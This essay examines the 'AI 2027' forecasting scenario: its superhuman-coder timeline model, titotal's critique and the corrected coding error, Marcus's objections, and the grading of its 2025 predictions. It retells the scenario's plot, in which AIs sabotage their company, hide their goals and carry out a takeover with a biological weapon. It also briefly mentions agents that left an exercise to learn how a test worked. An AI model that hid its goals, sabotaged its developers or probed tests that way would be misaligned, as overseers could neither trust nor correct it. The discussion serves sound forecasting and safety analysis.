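Lifland retold the plot in *50*, an interview with Filan (2026) on an AI safety podcast. AI systems improve in 2025 and 2026, especially at programming, and by early 2026 they make AI software progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be with people alone. In early 2027 the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, is close to automating all its programming, and China steals its model. The company's AIs then design better AIs, which leads to superintelligence within about a year. Meanwhile, the AIs develop goals of their own. Staff notice signs of sabotage, somebody leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

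The story has two endings. In one, the race continues, misaligned AIs come to run companies, governments and robot factories, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which happens to work. The authors considered the race ending more likely. They also tried to write a good ending in which people had much more time to make AI safe, but couldn't find political assumptions that seemed realistic. Their difficulty is weak evidence that such an ending is improbable, since other writers might have managed it.

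Lifland told Filan that the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. They wrote what they thought most likely on the main points, such as the timing and whether the AIs would be misaligned, but they knew that many details were improbable. For example, the AIs in the story come to want things like power and resources for their own sake, and Lifland recalled giving that outcome a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

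He also explained why they couldn't choose the most likely event at every step. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any single month is that it won't happen. But over 30 months it has about a 60% chance of happening at least once (1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.60), so a story made of best guesses would be too uneventful.

The year in the title was roughly the authors' *mode*, the year they thought most likely, and not their median. Suppose a forecaster gives powerful AI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 48% later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, and she gives a 75% chance that powerful AI won't arrive by the end of 2027.

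### How the timeline model worked

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supports the date with a separate model of when a company would have a *superhuman coder*. It defines this as an AI that does any programming task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the AI per human engineer on 5% of the company's computing power. In the story, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027.

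Their simpler method extrapolates METR's time horizon, using the version that requires success on 80% of tasks instead of half. The longest such horizon in early 2025 was 15 minutes. They had to rely on judgement to estimate how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work, while Lifland chose 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

They estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

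4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

| Doublings | Horizon reached | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 months | 18.4 months |
| 10 | About 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29.3 months |
| 16 | About 8 years of work | 72 months | 36.7 months |
| 50 | About 140 billion years of work | 225 months | 44.8 months |

The last column never goes above 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite at that point. The model also included the assumption that AI tools would speed up research, which made the forecast dates earlier.

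A second method started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would do these tasks as well as the best people, then added time for AI to gain each ability the tasks don't require, such as handling very large programs or working without feedback.

The simpler method gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median of 2027 for the superhuman coder. The second method gave Lifland 2028 and Jurkovic 2027. When they also considered factors outside the models, Lifland's median moved to 2030 and Jurkovic's to 2028. Three professional forecasters had a combined median of 2033. So when the story appeared, Lifland's own forecast was three years later than the story's date.

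### What titotal found wrong with it

In June 2025 titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, published a long critique of the model. One objection was that the superexponential curve reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months whether AI can now do tasks that take 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds, because the starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula above.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the full reply published in late 2025, argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is. This answers the objection about starting horizons of nanoseconds, but it doesn't show that the curve is right for a starting horizon of 15 minutes.

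They argue for this from the definition of the horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth would have to speed up at some point before such an AI arrived. They add that very long tasks mostly call for the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI with the skills for a one-year project needs little more for a two-year one. titotal had doubted this, because models learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of week-long ones.

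The argument from the definition gives a good reason to expect growth to speed up eventually, but it doesn't show when. Lifland's intuition from programming is that doublings become substantially easier somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months. He concedes that the model's curve speeds up too early by comparison.

Another objection was that the model left out uncertainty about two inputs. It drew most of its inputs at random from a range, thousands of times, but fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes and always had each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. The starting horizon matters little, because if the true value were half as large, the AI would need only one more doubling. The 10% figure matters much more, because the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months with 5% and after 30 months with 15%. Lifland let the 10% figure vary in an update to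 the model.

The most damaging test was to run the model backwards and compare it with the past. The superexponential version fitted METR's earlier results poorly. The model also implied that AI tools had slowed research a few years earlier, which the authors didn't believe.

The cause was a programming error. The model used a value halfway between today's research speed, 1.1 times the speed without AI, and the speed with a superhuman coder, which Lifland put at 8.5 times. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, which is 0.87 and gives a speed of 1.87. The program instead took the geometric mean of the speeds themselves, which is 3.06. Correcting this delayed the median date by nine months. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past much better, though the authors admit this was luck, since they hadn't tested the fit before publishing.

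Fitting the past is a weak test because METR had only 11 data points. titotal drew two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, that fitted the points about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecasters agreed with this part of the critique and said it could have appeared on their own blog. In effect, they accepted that the data couldn't settle the date and that they had to rely heavily on judgement.

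The RE-Bench method had a different problem. *Timelines Forecast* shows a curve, fitted to past scores, that predicts AI would match the best people in 2026, but titotal found that the simulation didn't use this curve. It used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The authors replied that they had meant the curve only to inform their estimates, made this clearer, and dropped RE-Bench from their next model. *Comments on AI 2027* objects to the method more broadly, because people discover new gaps whenever AI closes the known ones. A reply there accepts the warning but says that earlier tests were more obviously far from real work.

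titotal also noticed that the authors had publicised a graph of the time horizon that didn't come from their model. They later found an error in the graph's own formula as well.

They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. After all the corrections, the simpler method with Lifland's inputs gave a median of November 2029 instead of August 2027, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The original 80% interval, 2025 to 2039, included the corrected median.

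*AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the AI Futures Project's earlier model, forecasts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model did. Much of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before that point.

### One vivid story without the odds

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the scenario describes one future in thrilling detail and gives no probabilities for any others. He compares its effect on readers to that of the Linda experiment, in which added detail made a description seem more probable. He also complains that it leaves out the AI industry's long history of missed deadlines, and points out that one late step would delay every later one.

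His own calculation is much weaker. He supposes that the story needs eight unlikely things to happen, each with an independent 5% chance, and gets a probability of about 4 in 100 billion. This is the multiple stage fallacy again, because fast progress would make most of the steps more likely. Suppose fast progress has a 10% chance, each step has an independent 50% chance if progress is fast, and no step can happen otherwise. Each step still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of all eight is 0.1 × 0.5⁸, or about 1 in 2,600, which is ten million times his figure.

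His complaint about missing odds is fair. The authors published probabilities for when the superhuman coder would arrive, but none for the theft of the model, the vote or the biological weapon, and readers can't tell how likely each of the two endings is.

*AI 2027*'s authors defend the story mainly as a starting point for disagreement. Lifland told Filan that a concrete scenario lets other people say which parts they think wouldn't happen, and that he had found few scenarios that followed an AI takeover all the way through. *AI 2027* compares the exercise to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which prepare people for a war that nobody can predict in detail. The authors also held a contest for other scenarios, and titotal entered one called "Slopworld".

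titotal's critique partly supports this defence, since a vague prediction of powerful AI "soon" would have contained no formula to correct. But the corrected date appeared eight months after the story, and probably few of the people who had read the story ever saw it.

The two sides also disagree about how to act on such a model. titotal had seen people base life decisions on it and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland agrees in general but asks what "extreme uncertainty" means. If it means an equal chance in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance of powerful AI within five years is 0.5%, and a student can ignore it when deciding whether to go to law school. If it means giving some weight to what people at AI companies expect, the chance is much higher. *The practical value of flawed models* adds that preparing too late may do more harm than preparing too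 early, and expresses doubt that any AI policy plan would work well on every timeline.

### Grading the first year

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The project raised this estimate to "more like 75%" in a July 2026 note, and to between 70% and 90% in August.

Pace is the time a change was supposed to take divided by the time it took. In the story, AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October, six months after publication. By this simple calculation, the pace was about 2/6, or a third.

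| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025 | 74.5%, up from 72% |
| $18 billion in yearly revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| A lead of 3 to 9 months for the leading company | About 0 to 2 months |
| AI agents that are impressive but unreliable | Broadly correct |
| No more incidents in real use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 | Doubtful, because xAI's chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" |

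The time horizon grade depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Actual progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model, but only 66% as fast as in the faulty graph the authors had published.

The overall figure also depends on how the graders average. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders thought computing power mattered less than what AI could do with it, so they preferred to average within each subject first, which gave 58% to 66%. This choice is sensible, but they made it after they knew the results.

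The speed-up of AI research scored worst, at 17%. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this mostly reflected a lower estimate of the starting point. For example, if forecasters predict that the speed-up will grow from 10% to 30%, and later decide that it grew from 3% to 13%, it rose by half as much as they expected. But it scores only 15%, because the graders measure the change from the original estimate of 10%.

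AI Futures Project lowered the starting point because a METR experiment, published after the story, found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed, but people are poor judges of this. The uncertainty matters a great deal because, in the story, AI progresses from good programmers to superintelligence by speeding up AI research.

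The graders were scoring their own predictions, some of which were easy or vague. They acknowledge that one long passage about how companies train models was already true when they wrote it. A reader pointed out that they never name the company with the lead of up to two months, and objected that the story says companies update models "frequently" without saying how often.

A forecaster can use the pace to move the story's dates. From April 2025 it is 21 months to January 2027, when the rapid improvement begins, and 33 months to the end of that year, when it ends in superintelligence. Dividing both by the pace gives:

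| Pace | Rapid improvement begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |

This assumes a constant pace. The graders expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and for a pace of 65% they moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The next prediction will be harder to check. A typical run of the original model reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR's current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it may be impossible to tell whether the prediction came true.

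### What the pace can't test

If AI had progressed at exactly 100% of the story's pace, readers would have good reason to take its dates more seriously, but they would have learned almost nothing about whether the AIs will want to take over. A story in which AI improves just as fast and stays under control makes the same predictions about revenue, computing power and test scores in 2025.

Suppose a reader gives fast progress a 30% chance, and thinks a takeover has a 50% chance if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. Her total for a takeover is 22%. If she raises the chance of fast progress to 50% because of the grading, the total rises to 30%. But the grading gives her no reason to change her 50% estimate for a takeover if progress is fast.

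It will be hard to learn about AIs' goals by checking the story's predictions, because the AIs in it hide their goals once they become capable enough. Good behaviour by real AIs in 2026 is therefore compatible with both of the story's endings. A reader commenting under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* notes that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong, and suggests that research on models' internal workings might one day provide a measure. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents left their exercise to learn how a test worked, but this isn't evidence that they had a lasting goal like those in the story.

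### Errors in both directions

Kokotajlo had written an earlier dated scenario, the 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like," which described the next five years of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got nearly everything right, with some exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen.

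Scott Alexander, who praised the old scenario on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote the new one. People also remember a 2021 blog post only if its predictions came true. Luck alone is unlikely to explain so many correct claims, but Kokotajlo's next scenario will probably be somewhat less accurate than his best-known one.

Other forecasters have been too optimistic about AI on some measures and too pessimistic on others:

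| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, in a survey of forecasters | 88% | 81% |
| Combined revenue of the leading AI companies in 2025, in the same survey | About half the actual figure | Twice the forecast |
| Yearly gain in efficiency from better training methods, in an earlier model by Cotra | 30% | 200% |
| A hard coding benchmark, by the median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey | 14% | 33% so far |

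Cotra's model estimated when developers could afford to train an AI that would transform the economy. According to Alexander's review of the model, quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power they would get for their money. But she took her estimate of how fast training methods would improve mainly from research on an easy task, where the gains were smaller than at the frontier. Growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by about 4 over five years, while growth of 200% a year multiplies it by about 240. That error and a few smaller ones in the same direction were enough to spoil the forecast. She had said she was least sure of her estimate for training methods.

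A correct forecast of test scores doesn't show when powerful AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* concludes that forecasters as a group overestimated that year's scores, but shouldn't change their minds much as a result. It points out that people can expect the same scores and still disagree about dates, because some think benchmarks are weaker evidence of real ability. This may help explain why the date for "weakly general AI" on the forecasting site Metaculus moved later between 2025 and July 2026, although AI had done better on some tests than experts expected.

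Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. In 2025 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini reviewed people's ranges for future developments in AI and found that the true values fell outside them too often. *2025 in AI predictions* records one person who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. None did, so his Brier score was 0.36, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. Another offered to bet up to $100,000 that AI would prove theorems as competently as he could by the end of that year, and he was also wrong.

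### Which claims to trust

Forecasters have done best with measured quantities that were already changing steadily. *AI 2027* was within a factor of two on the overall pace and slightly underestimated revenue. Anyone using such a forecast should still test paces from about half to one and a half times the predicted pace, and check whether the forecast depends heavily on one poorly known number, as Cotra's did.

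Dates for particular products and abilities have been less reliable. *AI 2027* was right that companies would advertise personal assistants in mid-2025 and that few people would use them, but companies were already building such products. Kokotajlo's date for Diplomacy was about three years too late, while the date for the Millennium problem was too early. An ability may depend on one team's breakthrough, which is hard to predict from a smooth trend.

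The kind of response institutions make has been easier to foresee than its timing. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports, but his timing was off by more than a year. *AI 2027* depends on several such decisions, including a theft by China and a close vote by a small committee, so forecasters should give little weight to the dates or order it assigns them.

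Forecasts of how the systems themselves would behave have the weakest record, partly because few people have made predictions precise enough to grade. Training GPT-4o on insecure code had effects that surprised researchers, and *AI 2027* gave its own account of the AIs' goals at most about a 20% chance. Sceptics' predictions are also hard to grade. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicted that nothing particularly scary would happen by the end of 2027 and that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving". Some people would say that the attack on Hugging Face has already refuted the first prediction, but it doesn't specify what would count as scary, so others could reply that the attack wasn't scary enough.
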